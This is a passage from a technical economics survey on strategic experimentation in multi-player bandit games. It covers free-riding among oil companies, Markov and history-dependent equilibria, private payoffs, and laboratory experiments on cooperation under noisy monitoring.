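The companies are therefore playing a stochastic game in which the state is p. A company that explores expects to earn gp today, and the companies' actions determine how fast p falls and how likely it is to jump. In the standard version, everyone observes these actions, so there is no monitoring problem. A company using a Markov strategy chooses its effort based only on p, so it reacts to its rivals' past behaviour only through what it has learned from their results.

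This game is not irreducible, because p stays at 1 once it gets there and can only fall until someone makes a discovery. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019) note in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* that the folk theorems for stochastic games do not apply for this reason.

### When to give up

Consider first a company on its own. Exploring costs it s − gp a year in lost income. It makes a first discovery at rate λp, which raises its income from s to g forever. At a discount rate of r, this increase is worth (g − s)/r. The company stops when the cost of exploring a moment longer equals the expected gain:

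s − gp = λp(g − s)/r.

With μ = r/λ, the solution is

p₁* = μs/[(μ + 1)(g − s) + μs].

If N companies cooperate, a discovery benefits all of them, so the right side of the condition is N times as large. This is equivalent to replacing μ with μ/N. Keller and colleagues derive the same two cutoffs by solving the full dynamic problem.

With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, μ is 1. A lone company then stops exploring at a belief of 1/3. At that belief, exploring costs it 1/3 a year and gives it a one-in-thirty chance each year of a gain worth 10. Two cooperating companies stop at 1/4. A company that ignores the future compares only current income, so it stops at s/g = 1/2.

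The table shows what these cutoffs mean for companies that start with a belief of 1/2.

| | Belief at which exploration stops | Company-years of failure before stopping | Chance of abandoning a good site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that ignores the future | 1/2 | 0 | 100% |
| Lone company | 1/3 | 6.9 | 50% |
| Two cooperating companies | 1/4 | 11.0 | 33% |

### Free-riding slows exploration

Now suppose that each company acts in its own interest. Let u(p) be a company's average payoff. One full-time explorer, whether the company itself or a rival, produces information that is worth

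b(p) = λp[g − u(p) − (1 − p)u′(p)]/r

to the company. The term g − u(p) is its gain from a discovery, and the term with u′(p) is the loss as it grows more pessimistic without one. The cost of exploring is c(p) = s − gp.

Cooperating companies explore as long as b exceeds c/N, because all N share the benefit, while a company acting in its own interest explores only if b exceeds c. As two companies on the efficient path approach the belief of 1/4, each gains only about half of what its own exploration costs, so each would rather stop and watch the other. Keller and colleagues prove that this incentive makes every Markov perfect equilibrium inefficient.

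There is exactly one symmetric Markov equilibrium. At high beliefs everyone explores full-time, and at low beliefs nobody does. In between, each company spends a fraction k of its effort on exploring and is indifferent about exploring more or less, so b = c. Its payoff exceeds s by the value of what it learns from the others, which is (N − 1)kb. Substituting c for b gives

k(p) = [u(p) − s]/[(N − 1)c(p)].

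The payoff u follows from the condition b = c, which is a differential equation, and from the requirement that u equals s where exploration ends. In the example, this happens at 1/3, and

u(p) = 3p − (1 − p) ln[2p/(1 − p)].

Two companies then explore full-time only while p is above 0.456. Below that, their effort falls quickly.

| Belief | Share of effort each company spends exploring | Years of failure until the belief falls this low | Years if both explored full-time |
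|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 79% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.40 | 14% | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.35 | 0.6% | 45 | 3.1 |

The belief keeps approaching 1/3, the lone company's cutoff, but never reaches it. The companies lose because the belief moves far too slowly, and because they would stop at the same cutoff as a lone company even though together they have more to gain from a discovery.

Adding companies makes the slowdown worse. At a belief of 0.4, two companies together do 27 percent as much exploring as one full-time explorer, three do 21 percent and ten do 15 percent. Each company's payoff at this belief is 1.027 in all three cases, because the added companies' exploration only replaces exploration by the others.

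### Taking turns

The companies can explore faster if they take turns. If a company stays at the old site while one rival explores full-time, the company's payoff exceeds s by b, so it should join in if u(p) − s is greater than c(p). If nobody else is exploring, the company should explore whenever its payoff from exploring is above s.

Keller and colleagues use these rules to work backwards from the end. The last company to explore, here called the second company, stops at a belief of 1/3, just as it would if it were alone. Just above 1/3, it explores while the first company watches and earns more. At a belief of 0.436, the first company's payoff reaches 1.127, which is enough to make exploring worthwhile whatever the second company does. The second company's payoff is only 1.055 at that belief, so above it the second company prefers to watch. The two companies must therefore swap roles at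 least once.

In the most unequal equilibrium with this structure, play starting from a belief of 1/2 goes as follows if nobody finds anything:

- Both companies explore for about ten months, until the belief falls to 0.458.
- The first company explores alone for another ten months, until the belief is 0.436.
- The second company explores alone for 4.4 years, until the belief is 1/3, and then gives up.

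The first company expects 1.190 and the second 1.143. Their average of 1.167 is higher than the 1.147 that each expects in the symmetric equilibrium, although the second company does slightly worse than it would there. If they swap roles more often, they can share the burden almost equally, and each can expect close to 1.168.

This also explains why the companies cannot all use simple cutoffs, exploring full-time above some belief and never below it. The company with the lower cutoff would have to keep exploring after the other had switched to watching, but it would then rather watch too.

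All equilibria with finitely many swaps involve the same 6.9 company-years of failed exploration and differ only in how quickly the companies complete them. Das, Klein and Schmid (2019), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, find that when one of two players has a better technology for exploring, the amount of experimentation is likewise the same in every Markov perfect equilibrium, but the expected time until the players learn the truth varies.

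In continuous time, companies can extend exploration by swapping infinitely often, with shorter and shorter turns, so that neither has a last turn. A company that skips its turn keeps the belief from falling to the level at which its rival takes over, so it loses the benefit of the rival's next turn. Exploration can continue almost to the efficient cutoff of 1/4, but it is still too slow because only one company explores at a time. Hörner and colleagues point out that these equilibria have no counterpart in a game with separate periods, however short.

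### Encouraging others to explore

In the model of Bolton and Harris, the risky arm yields a continuous return with Brownian noise, so both good and bad news arrive gradually. A player who experiments now may produce good news that leads the others to experiment more, and the player then learns from their results. Bolton and Harris found that this prospect partly offsets free-riding. In the symmetric equilibrium, it keeps players experimenting at beliefs where a lone player would stop.

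In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, Keller and Rady (2010) identify two conditions for this encouragement effect. Experimenting now must make the others more likely to experiment later, and their later experiments must benefit the player who went first. The oil companies fail the second condition. Only a discovery would bring the others back to the new site, but after a discovery there is nothing left to learn. A company exploring at a belief of 1/3 therefore gains no more from a discovery than a lone company would, and it stops at the same belief.

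Keller and Rady restore the effect by letting a bad arm produce successes too, but less often. In a numerical example by Hörner and colleagues, five players have a discount rate of 1, the safe arm pays 1, and each success is worth 1.5. Successes arrive at rate 1 if the arm is good and 0.2 if it is bad.

A lone player would stop at a belief of 0.455. A success at that point raises the belief to 0.81, and in the symmetric equilibrium all five players then use the risky arm full-time. There is still almost a one-in-five chance that the arm is bad, so the others' results help the first player decide whether to continue. This makes it worthwhile to experiment slightly longer, until the belief falls to 0.450. If the players cooperated, they would continue until it fell to 0.270.

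The effect is therefore small in this example, but Keller and Rady prove that it occurs in every Markov perfect equilibrium of their model. The effect also makes taking turns more attractive. When the oil companies swap roles only finitely many times, the last explorer is worse off near the end than in the symmetric equilibrium. When a single success is not conclusive, players can take turns in a way that benefits all of them, including the last to experiment.

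Encouragement also disappears if players do not discount the future. According to *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019), their best replies then no longer depend on their continuation payoffs, which would include the value of others' future experiments.

A different kind of encouragement can arise if players see what the others try but not the results. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) study two players who take turns. A success again proves that the arm is good. A player who continues after a failure may appear to have succeeded, and the other player may then experiment too. If the arm is bad, the players in any pure equilibrium stop after at least the socially optimal number of attempts and at most twice that number.

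### What the Markov restriction costs

Under Markov strategies, a company that free-rides faces no punishment except that everyone learns more slowly. The table compares payoffs in the oil example when two companies start from a belief of 1/2. The payoff for strategies that use history is the limit as the time between decisions shrinks to zero.

| Behaviour | Average payoff per company |
|---|---|
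| Each company acts alone and sees only its own results | 1.125 |
| Symmetric Markov equilibrium | 1.147 |
| Markov equilibrium with frequent swaps | 1.168 |
| Best equilibrium using history | 1.177 |
| Full cooperation | 1.192 |

Full cooperation raises a company's payoff by 0.067 compared with acting alone. The symmetric Markov equilibrium achieves about a third of this gain, frequent swaps achieve 64 percent, and the best equilibrium using history achieves 77 percent. Much of the loss in the symmetric equilibrium therefore comes from how the companies divide the work, and they can improve that division without using history.

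The remaining 23 percent is not due to the Markov restriction. When a single success proves that the arm is good, Hörner and colleagues show that strategies that depend on history can keep all players experimenting at full speed until their belief falls to the cutoff at which a lone player would stop, but no further. Renault and colleagues find the same limit in their two-player game when results are public. If the arm is bad, the number of attempts is the same in every Nash equilibrium and generally too low.

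The restriction matters more when a single success is not conclusive. In the five-player example, the symmetric Markov equilibrium gives players none of the gain from cooperation at a belief of 0.450, because they have just stopped experimenting. The best equilibrium using history gives them 52.5 percent of that gain and keeps them experimenting until the belief falls to 0.399. With Brownian noise, as in Bolton and Harris's model, the restriction accounts for the entire efficiency loss. Hörner and colleagues prove that players who can change their actions often enough can get arbitrarily close to the efficient payoff if their strategies can depend on history.

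## Shared experimentation when play can depend on history

Players who remember what the others did can punish free-riding. In the standard bandit model they cannot keep their results secret from a free-rider, so the only punishment is to stop experimenting. Hörner and colleagues work out how much experimentation this threat can support. In their version, players can change arms only at times 0, Δ, 2Δ and so on, because strategies that react to observed actions are hard to define in continuous time. Everyone sees all actions and results, as well as a public random draw in every period.

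### The best and worst payoff at each belief

The state is the players' common belief p that the risky arm is good, and each belief has its own set of equilibrium payoffs. In a strongly symmetric equilibrium all players get the same payoff, so each set can be described by its highest payoff, High(p), and its lowest, Low(p). Since p can take infinitely many values, the unknowns are the two functions High and Low.

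Let k be 1 if the players are supposed to use the risky arm and 0 if they are supposed to use the safe one. Let u(k, p) be the expected payoff per period from that arm, and let E_K be the expected value over next period's belief p′ when K players experiment. The N players can sustain k at belief p if

(1 − δ) u(k, p) + δ E_{Nk}[High(p′)] ≥ max over k′ of {(1 − δ) u(k′, p) + δ E_{(N−1)k+k′}[Low(p′)]}.

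The left side is a player's payoff if everyone complies and the best equilibrium follows. The right side is the payoff from the best reply today if the worst equilibrium follows. High(p) is the largest value of the left side among the actions the players can sustain, and Low(p) is the smallest value of the right side.

Each function therefore depends on the other. A lower Low deters more deviations, which allows a higher High. A higher High makes players willing to accept a worse period now for a better future, which allows a lower Low. If a pure strongly symmetric equilibrium exists at every belief, the true functions solve these equations, and any other solution lies between them. This parallels the earlier result that the equilibrium set is the largest self-generating set.

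Hörner and colleagues computed the two functions for five players with a discount rate of 1 and periods of length 0.1. The safe arm yields 2. The risky arm yields an average of 2.5 if good and 1.5 if bad, with Brownian noise that has a standard deviation of 1 over one unit of time. At low beliefs the players can sustain only the safe arm, and at high beliefs only the risky one. In between they can sustain either, so the best equilibrium uses the risky arm and the worst uses the safe arm. Both functions jump where the set of sustainable actions changes.

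The program starts from the payoffs of full cooperation and of a lone player in continuous time, and applies the equations repeatedly. It converged reliably for short periods, but there is no proof that it always does. The earlier guarantee required a starting set that contains every equilibrium payoff. With periods of fixed length, the worst equilibrium payoff can fall slightly below the lone player's payoff in continuous time, so the guarantee does not apply to this starting point.

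### Punishing by giving up

The equilibria need only two phases. In the normal phase, everyone uses the risky arm as long as the belief is above a low cutoff. If one player deviates, a punishment phase begins, in which everyone uses the safe arm unless the belief is very close to 1. Another deviation prolongs the punishment. If everyone complies, the public draw determines each period whether they return to the normal phase.

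In the example, a lone player would stop experimenting at a belief of 1/3. Below that, the players stay with the safe arm without a promised reward, because nobody wants to experiment alone. At higher beliefs, the chance of returning to the normal phase has to make up for the lost experimentation. At a belief of 1/2, full cooperation is worth 2.123 and experimenting alone is worth 2.063. With periods of length 0.01, if play returns to cooperation with a chance of about 1 percent each period, everyone's payoff stays at about the lone player's level.

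When periods are short, the players have no harsher punishment available, because any player can ignore the others and experiment alone. They also don't have to single out the offender. All actions are visible, so there are no false alarms and the players never carry out the threat. Hörner and colleagues prove that, in the limit of short periods, equilibria that treat players differently cannot raise the average payoff.

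### Why continuous noise allows efficiency

Cooperating players in the example would stop experimenting at a belief of 0.19. If they try to sustain a cutoff of 0.25, free-riding is hardest to deter just above this cutoff, because experimentation is about to end anyway.

A player who switches to the safe arm for one period saves about 0.25Δ, but the others then stop experimenting. The player would want to experiment alone only if the others' results from that period raised the belief from 0.25 to above 1/3, which is very unlikely when periods are short.

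If the player complies, the belief is about as likely to rise as to fall. After a fall, everyone stops and gets 2, as they would have after a deviation. After a rise, they continue and expect more than 2. A Brownian path typically moves by an amount proportional to √Δ, so the possibility of a rise is worth roughly 0.04√Δ. For short periods this is much more than the saving.

| Length of a period | Saved by switching to the safe arm | Expected future payoff lost |
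|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0054 |
| 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.0015 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000025 | 0.00044 |

The loss depends on a kink in the payoff function, which is flat below the cutoff and slopes upward above it. The kink flattens as the cutoff approaches the efficient one, so the periods must be shorter. By this calculation, a cutoff of 0.20 requires periods of about 0.002 or less.

The main theorem follows from this argument. If the risky arm's payoff has a Brownian component that carries any information about the arm's quality, then as periods shrink, the best strongly symmetric payoff converges to the fully cooperative payoff at every belief. This holds even if the players also learn from occasional jumps. In the cartel with frequent moves, Brownian noise had the opposite effect because it hid the firms' actions, whereas here it only slows learning about the arm.

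The theorem describes a limit, and Hörner and colleagues warn that other ways of dividing time into periods might give different results.

### When news arrives in jumps

Suppose instead that players learn only from successes, which arrive at random and are more frequent if the arm is good. When the belief is just above the cutoff, a period without a success brings it below, and everyone stops whether or not somebody deviated. The players can therefore punish a deviation only if a success arrives.

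Let λ(p) now be the expected rate of successes from one player's experiments, j the belief after a success, and c(p) the cost of experimenting. Let V(j) be a player's payoff if everyone then continues down to the same cutoff, and V₁(j) the payoff of a lone player. The lowest cutoff that the players can sustain satisfies

Nλ(p)[V(j) − s] − (N − 1)λ(p)[V₁(j) − s] = r c(p),

unless the efficient cutoff already does so. The left side is what a player loses by deviating: one experiment fewer, and a worse payoff after any success by the others. Both sides are proportional to the length of the period, so shortening it does not help as it does with Brownian noise.

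In the earlier five-player example, this condition gives the cutoff of 0.399. A success at that belief raises it to 0.77, where continued cooperation is worth 1.270 and experimenting alone is worth 1.231. The future gain is about 5 × 0.52 × 0.270 = 0.70 for a player who complies and 4 × 0.52 × 0.231 = 0.48 for one who deviates. The difference of 0.22 equals what a player gives up now by experimenting. The punishment is weak because after a success the arm looks good enough for the deviator to experiment alone.

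The players can reach the efficient cutoff exactly when a success at that cutoff leaves the belief no higher than the lone player's cutoff. In that case, if one player deviates, the others can stop all experimentation, even after good news. Deviating would lose a player the whole value of cooperation, so a player deciding whether to deviate faces the same choice as a social planner.

Successes must therefore be only weak evidence that an arm is good. Suppose a bad arm in the example produces successes at half the rate of a good arm, instead of a fifth. A lone player then stops at 0.270.

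| Number of players | Efficient cutoff | Belief after a success at that cutoff | Can they reach efficiency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.186 | 0.314 | No |
| 8 | 0.155 | 0.269 | Yes |

Efficiency is easier to reach with more players or more patience. But if a bad arm produces successes at most 1/N times as often as a good one, patience alone is never enough. The original example lies exactly on this boundary.

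After a discovery, the oil companies all explore forever, so they cannot punish one another. The condition then reduces to the lone company's comparison of costs and benefits, so exploration cannot continue below the lone company's cutoff.

Hörner, Klein and Rady (2015), in *Strongly Symmetric Equilibria in Bandit Games*, explain why the companies can explore at full speed even down to that point. If nobody can punish a deviation in the last period, the threat might also fail in the period before, and so on back to the start. This does not happen because the game with separate periods has several symmetric Markov equilibria close to the lone player's cutoff. Players can reward compliance at higher beliefs with a better one and punish deviations with a worse one. They may have to randomise near the cutoff, but the range of beliefs where this is necessary vanishes as periods shrink.

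### Hidden effort and procrastination

These equilibria rely on everyone seeing who experiments. Suppose two oil companies start with a belief of 1/2 and are both supposed to explore for a year, but one secretly does nothing. If there is no discovery, the honest company thinks that two company-years of exploration have failed and lowers its belief to 0.450. The deviator knows that only one has failed, so its belief is 0.475. It is more optimistic than its partner, which is unaware that their beliefs differ.

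Bonatti and Hörner (2011), in *Collaborating*, study this problem for a team whose members see whether a joint project has succeeded but not how hard the others work. They find that free-riding leads to procrastination as well as lower effort. The team works less and less over time but keeps working until the project succeeds.

A simple version shows why. Success ends the project and is worth v to each of N partners. Full-time work costs c a year, and if the project is feasible, it produces a success at rate λ. Let k be the share of time each partner works. In a symmetric equilibrium with part-time work, partners are indifferent between working now and working slightly later:

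r(pλv − c) = pλ(N − 1)k × c.

The left side is the loss from delaying the net return from the work. The right side is the chance that the others succeed in the meantime, multiplied by the cost that the partner then saves. A partner who postpones work stays more optimistic than the others and so still finds the work worth doing later.

With v = 2, c = 1, λ = 1 and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the results are as follows.

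| Number of partners | Effort of each at a belief of 0.9 | Years without success until the belief falls to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 8.9% | 13.9 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 18.5 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 25.0 |

A larger team works less in total, which agrees with Bonatti and Hörner's finding that the delay until success grows with the number of members. They show that deadlines help by limiting how long anyone can postpone work. Better monitoring does not necessarily help. If effort depends only on beliefs, partners who see someone shirk stay optimistic and work more later, which rewards the shirking.

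Deadlines can create another problem if partners learn privately whether their own efforts have succeeded. Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014), in *Delay and Deadlines*, find that unsuccessful partners free-ride while the deadline is far away, and that as it approaches, successful partners hide their success to keep the others working.

### Visible choices and private results

If results are private but choices are visible, as in the game that Renault and colleagues study, players can mistake continued exploration for a sign of success. Suppose two oil companies take turns deciding whether to explore, each once a year. A year's exploration of a good site makes a discovery with probability 0.1, the discount factor is 0.9, and both companies initially believe the site is good with probability 1/2. If results are public, they give up after 7 failed trials, although giving up after 10 would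 be socially optimal.

With private results, always giving up this early cannot be an equilibrium. If it were, a company that continued would convince its rival that it had found oil, and the rival would explore too. An unsuccessful company could therefore pay for one trial and learn from two, although it would learn the rival's result a year later. This is worthwhile down to a belief of 0.276, which Renault and colleagues call the encouragement cutoff, whereas a lone company would stop at 0.345.

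In equilibrium, each company allows for the possibility that the other is pretending, so neither is fooled. They also cannot encourage each other forever. If a company would keep exploring whatever it found, its rival would learn nothing from seeing it explore, and would eventually stop because of its own failures.

In any pure equilibrium, 10 failed trials of its own are enough to bring a company's belief below the encouragement cutoff. This keeps the two companies' combined number of failed trials below 20, and the number is at least 10. The general lower bound is one trial below the optimum. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, therefore describe experimentation in pure equilibria as never significantly below the optimal level.

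These bounds assume that a player who returns to the safe arm reveals a lack of success, since a successful player would never do so. Under this assumption, a pure equilibrium may not exist. If players randomise, the only general guarantee is that they make at least as many trials as they would with public results. More trials do not necessarily mean higher payoffs, because players may continue after trials stop being worthwhile, and they learn of each other's successes late.

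Players who can also talk have better options. *Strategic experimentation with private payoffs* (Heidhues, Rady and Strack, 2015) allows messages that don't directly affect payoffs in a similar game with simultaneous choices. When results are public, experimentation ends at the cutoff a lone player would use, even if a mediator helps coordinate play. When results are private, truthful reporting is easy to sustain because a player who falsely announced a success would make the other use the risky arm forever, and could then learn nothing from the other's choices.

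The companies can do even better by delaying their reports. Suppose both now choose every year and start with a belief of 0.8. The symmetric optimum is for both to explore for 12 years and give up if all 24 trials fail. If they reported every year, they would become pessimistic and start to free-ride, but they can avoid this by staying silent until the end. After 11 failures of its own, a company still has a belief of 0.56, so exploring pays more than the old site even in the current year. Heidhues and colleagues show that players can reach the symmetric optimum in this way if they start optimistic enough.

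They also have a scheme that works from any initial belief at which experimenting is worthwhile, if periods are short enough. If one player pauses too early, the other concludes that the deviator has succeeded and then uses the risky arm forever without reporting anything, so the deviator learns nothing more. Renault and colleagues reject this kind of belief because a player who had succeeded would have no reason to pause.

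### Excluding free-riders from shared information

If players can choose who receives their results, they can punish a free-rider without stopping their own experiments. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, design a scheme of this kind for m agents who choose among K arms over T periods. Their examples include hospitals sharing trial data and AI agents working on similar tasks. Agents can prove which arm they used and what reward it gave, but they may withhold this information. They cannot pay each other or sign binding contracts.

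In each period, an agent compares the expected future reward from staying in the group with the reward from learning alone. Those who stay follow a shared learning algorithm and exchange information in three steps:

1. Each agent reveals which arm it used.
2. Agents who used the prescribed arm exchange their rewards.
3. They forward all the rewards they have received to one another.

The order matters because if agents exchanged rewards first, one of them could use the arm that currently looks best, collect the others' results and then leave. The last step ensures that all remaining members have the same information and agree on who should stay.

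This scheme is a Nash equilibrium if the method agents use when learning alone is optimal for a lone agent. Barnea and colleagues extend it to a subgame perfect equilibrium by having agents first report any past deviation. At least two agents observe every deviation, so none of them gains by denying it. Once agents report a deviation, they all learn alone from then on.

The guarantee bounds regret, the expected reward an agent loses compared with always using the best arm. If the shared algorithm gives every agent the same instruction, regret is no higher than if everyone followed the algorithm unconditionally. With Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm, the bound grows like √(KT/m) + K, apart from logarithmic factors. With m = 100 agents, the first term is a tenth of its value for a single agent.

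The guarantee is weaker if agents have different roles. If the algorithm picks one agent at random to do most of the exploring, and that agent would do better alone, the agent leaves. The algorithm then picks another, who leaves for the same reason, and the group gradually breaks up. Barnea and colleagues can then bound an agent's regret only by adding up the worst-treated agent's expected loss in every period.

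### Where the recursive method applies

The recursive method requires that players always have a common state and agree on what each promise is worth. The models in this section differ in whether they meet this requirement.

| Model | Does the method apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public actions and results (Hörner and colleagues) | Yes | All players have the same belief after every history, including after a deviation. |
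| Hidden effort, public success (Bonatti and Hörner) | No | After a hidden deviation, the same future play is worth something different to the deviator, who has a different belief. |
| Public actions, private results (Renault and colleagues) | No | Players must also form beliefs about what the others have seen and what they believe. |
| Private results with messages (Heidhues and colleagues) | Only with immediate, truthful reports | Such reports restore a common belief, but delayed reports leave beliefs private in the meantime. |
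| Verifiable results that agents may withhold (Barnea and colleagues) | Not in general | If all comply, group members share a history and can calculate the value of the scheme backwards from the last period. After a deviation, their information may differ. |

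## How people and learning algorithms behave under noisy monitoring

The theory usually allows many equilibria, from permanent defection to nearly full cooperation, and does not predict which one players will choose. The records of the railway cartel could not show which one the railways chose, because nobody knows which signals they reacted to. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and the noise and sees every choice.

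Laboratory games cannot last forever, so experimenters end them at random. After each period the game continues with probability δ, which gives players who want to maximize their earnings the same incentives as a discount factor of δ. When a game ends, subjects start another with a new partner, so they can learn from one game to the next.

### Payoffs as the signal gets noisier

In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) had 240 students play a prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9 and these payoffs.

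| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 25, 25 | 15, 28 |
| **Defect** | 28, 15 | 16, 16 |

After each period, both players saw the same number. It was 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had, and 16 if neither had, with a random error added in each case. The size of the error varied between groups. Players learned their earnings only at the end of each game, so this number was their only evidence about the other player.

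We can compare the results with the best strongly symmetric equilibrium, in which both players are punished together. A very low number is the strongest evidence of defection. Let R be how many times likelier such a number is after one player defects than after both cooperate. If permanent defection is worth 0 and permanent cooperation 1, defecting gains 1/3 for one period, and the best symmetric payoff is

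1 − (1/3)/(R − 1).

The partnership's payoff of 1.75 follows from the same formula, with a maximum of 2, a gain of 1 and R = 5. If R is below 4/3, players who punish together cannot cooperate at all, however patient they are.

| What subjects saw | R | Best symmetric payoff | Average payoff in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number without error | – | 1 | 0.85 |
| Error with standard deviation 1.4 | 7.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
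| Error with standard deviation 5.7 | 1.65 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Error with standard deviation 14.1 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Nothing | – | 0 | 0.27 |
| The other's action, but with a new partner every period | – | 0 | 0.42 |

More noise lowered payoffs, as the theory predicts, but by much less than the bound implies. Subjects earned less than the best symmetric equilibrium payoff when the signal was precise and more than that payoff when it was noisy.

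Unequal treatment of the players does not explain the excess. With an error of 5.7, players who took turns cooperating would average 0.61, and the scoring method for patient players shows that no pure-strategy PPE gives them a higher average. In the last two rows, the only equilibrium is to defect in every period. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that mistakes may be responsible. Mistakes lower payoffs when players should nearly always cooperate and raise them when players should always defect.

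Behaviour moved closer to the theory's predictions with experience. Cooperation rose over the session in the first three groups and fell in the other three. By the last game, 85 percent of opening moves were cooperative in the first three groups and 41 percent in the others.

Subjects did not use the rare, harsh punishments that are optimal according to the bang-bang theorem. With an error of 1.4, the best grim trigger ends cooperation permanently when the number falls below about 15.6, which happens in only 0.6 percent of periods if both players cooperate. Aoyagi and Fréchette compared their general model of behavior with a simpler rule, under which a subject cooperates if the latest number is above some threshold and defects otherwise. The simpler rule fit the data about as well at every noise level except an error of 5.7, which is too large for the rule to be an equilibrium with any threshold.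 The rule resembles the partners' rule of working after a good signal and shirking after a bad one.

### Slow to punish

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), 384 subjects at Harvard could give up 2 points so that their partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the group. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, and in the main groups the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Both players saw the moves as carried out, so the signals were public, but only the player who had made a move knew whether the computer had reversed it.

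With these payoffs, the share of intended moves that are cooperative equals the share of the possible gain that players get. We can therefore make another comparison with the symmetric bound, which we can calculate from the payoffs and error rate. The data come from the last four games of each session.

| Benefit to the partner | Best symmetric payoff, as a share of the possible gain | Cooperative choices | Return to cooperation immediately after punishing |
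|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 32% | 15% |
| 4 | 72% | 49% | 18% |
| 5 | 87% | 61% | 33% |
| 8 | 94% | 59% | 32% |

Subjects again fell short of the bound where cooperation was possible and exceeded it where cooperation was not possible. Players here can also see whose move looked like a defection, so equilibria that punish only that player may exceed the bound.

Where cooperation was an equilibrium, subjects who had so far seen only cooperation did not punish a first defection 63 to 67 percent of the time. Many said afterwards that they had assumed it was an error. The most common cooperative strategies punished only after two or three bad periods in a row. Two apparent defections in a row are much better evidence than one, so these strategies pool evidence as review strategies do, but over very few periods.

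Noise also changes which of these strategies are equilibria. One strategy cooperates until two consecutive periods have had a defection, then defects forever. At a benefit of 8, it is an equilibrium with errors but not without them. Without errors, a player can exploit it by defecting once at the start without being punished. With errors, another defection might follow by accident and end cooperation, so even one defection is risky. "Tit for two tats", which punishes for only one period after two defections in a row, was also popular but is never an equilibrium here, because a player can exploit it by defecting every other period.

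Fudenberg and colleagues varied the error rate while keeping the benefit at 8.

| Chance that a move is reversed | Cooperative choices | First defection overlooked | Return to cooperation immediately after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

A small amount of noise did not reduce cooperation, because subjects became more tolerant. But behaviour remained diverse. At the error rate of 1/8, between 14 and 23 percent of subjects always defected, even where cooperation was an equilibrium and cooperative strategies earned more. At the lower error rates, 5 to 7 percent did. The authors conclude that subjects had not fully learned how others played. The entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's replication database lists one replication of the study, which succeeded.

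### Public, private and correlated signals

With private signals, cooperative equilibria require carefully adjusted randomisation or delicate reasoning about beliefs. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) tested whether people therefore cooperate less. Subjects played a prisoner's dilemma with the same expected payoffs under perfect, public and private monitoring. In the design described in Aoyagi and colleagues' 2015 working paper, the game continued with probability 0.9, and under imperfect monitoring each player's action produced a signal that was wrong 10 percent of the time. Under public monitoring both players saw both signals, while under private monitoring each saw only the signal of the other's action.

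Subjects sustained cooperation in all three versions, and the working paper describes the rate under private monitoring as comparable to the rates in the other two. The most common cooperative strategies punished a single defection under perfect monitoring but overlooked a single bad signal when monitoring was noisy. After punishing, subjects with private signals were less willing to return to cooperation than subjects with public signals.

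However, they may not have been playing the equilibria that theorists have constructed. The working paper cites an experiment by Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama in which subjects responded more strongly to private signals when the signals were more accurate. In a belief-free equilibrium based only on the latest signal, they would respond less strongly, because a weaker response to a more accurate signal is enough to keep players indifferent.

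Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, compared two versions of a repeated game, one of which let subjects punish defection without false alarms. In both, signals were public and wrong 20 percent of the time, and the game continued with probability 0.8 after each round. In the first version, two players who chose the same action always received identical signals about their actions, even when the signals were wrong. A player who had cooperated and saw differing signals could therefore be certain that the other had defected. In the second version, the signals were independent.

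The expected payoffs were 26 each for mutual cooperation and 16 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector expected 34 and the cooperator 8. With correlated signals, cooperating until the signals differ is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.54. With independent signals, the corresponding grim trigger requires a δ of at least 0.81, just above the value in the experiment.

Bao and colleagues conclude that no cooperative PPE exists with independent signals, but they derive the threshold only for grim trigger. Taking turns cooperating, and stopping cooperation forever after a bad signal about the player whose turn it was, is a PPE at δ = 0.8. However, it gives players on average only about 28 percent of the gain from full cooperation.

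The 136 subjects in the analysis cooperated 78 percent of the time with correlated signals and 79 percent with independent ones, but they did notice the correlation. After cooperating and seeing a good signal about themselves but a bad one about their partner, 33 percent cooperated again when signals were correlated, compared with 79 percent when they were independent. Certainty that their partner had defected made subjects less tolerant, and because some did defect, cooperation broke down more often when signals were correlated. Over the first five periods of later games, it fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 9 points when signals were independent.

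The share of subjects who used the correlation is less certain. The main estimate is that 56 percent followed a strategy based on whether the signals matched, but the figure falls to 32 percent when the analysis allows for more alternative strategies. Subjects could chat for two minutes before each game. This may help explain why they cooperated so much when signals were independent, and it makes the results a poor guide to firms that cannot talk to each other.

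Laboratory evidence on frequent moves is more limited. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, varied how long subjects in a duopoly had to wait before changing their output. Reacting quickly normally makes collusion easier, because a cheater profits for less time before the other firm responds. When subjects saw only a noisy price, this advantage disappeared. The result fits the argument that more frequent decisions leave less evidence about each one, although the theory predicts that collusion collapses completely when periods are very short.

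### Do people free-ride on experiments?

Hoelzemann and Klein (2018), in *Bandits in the Lab*, tested the game of the oil companies. They found strong support for free-riding, and subjects did not follow simple cutoffs. Some subjects were "lonely pioneers", who experimented while the others watched, and subjects often switched between the two options.

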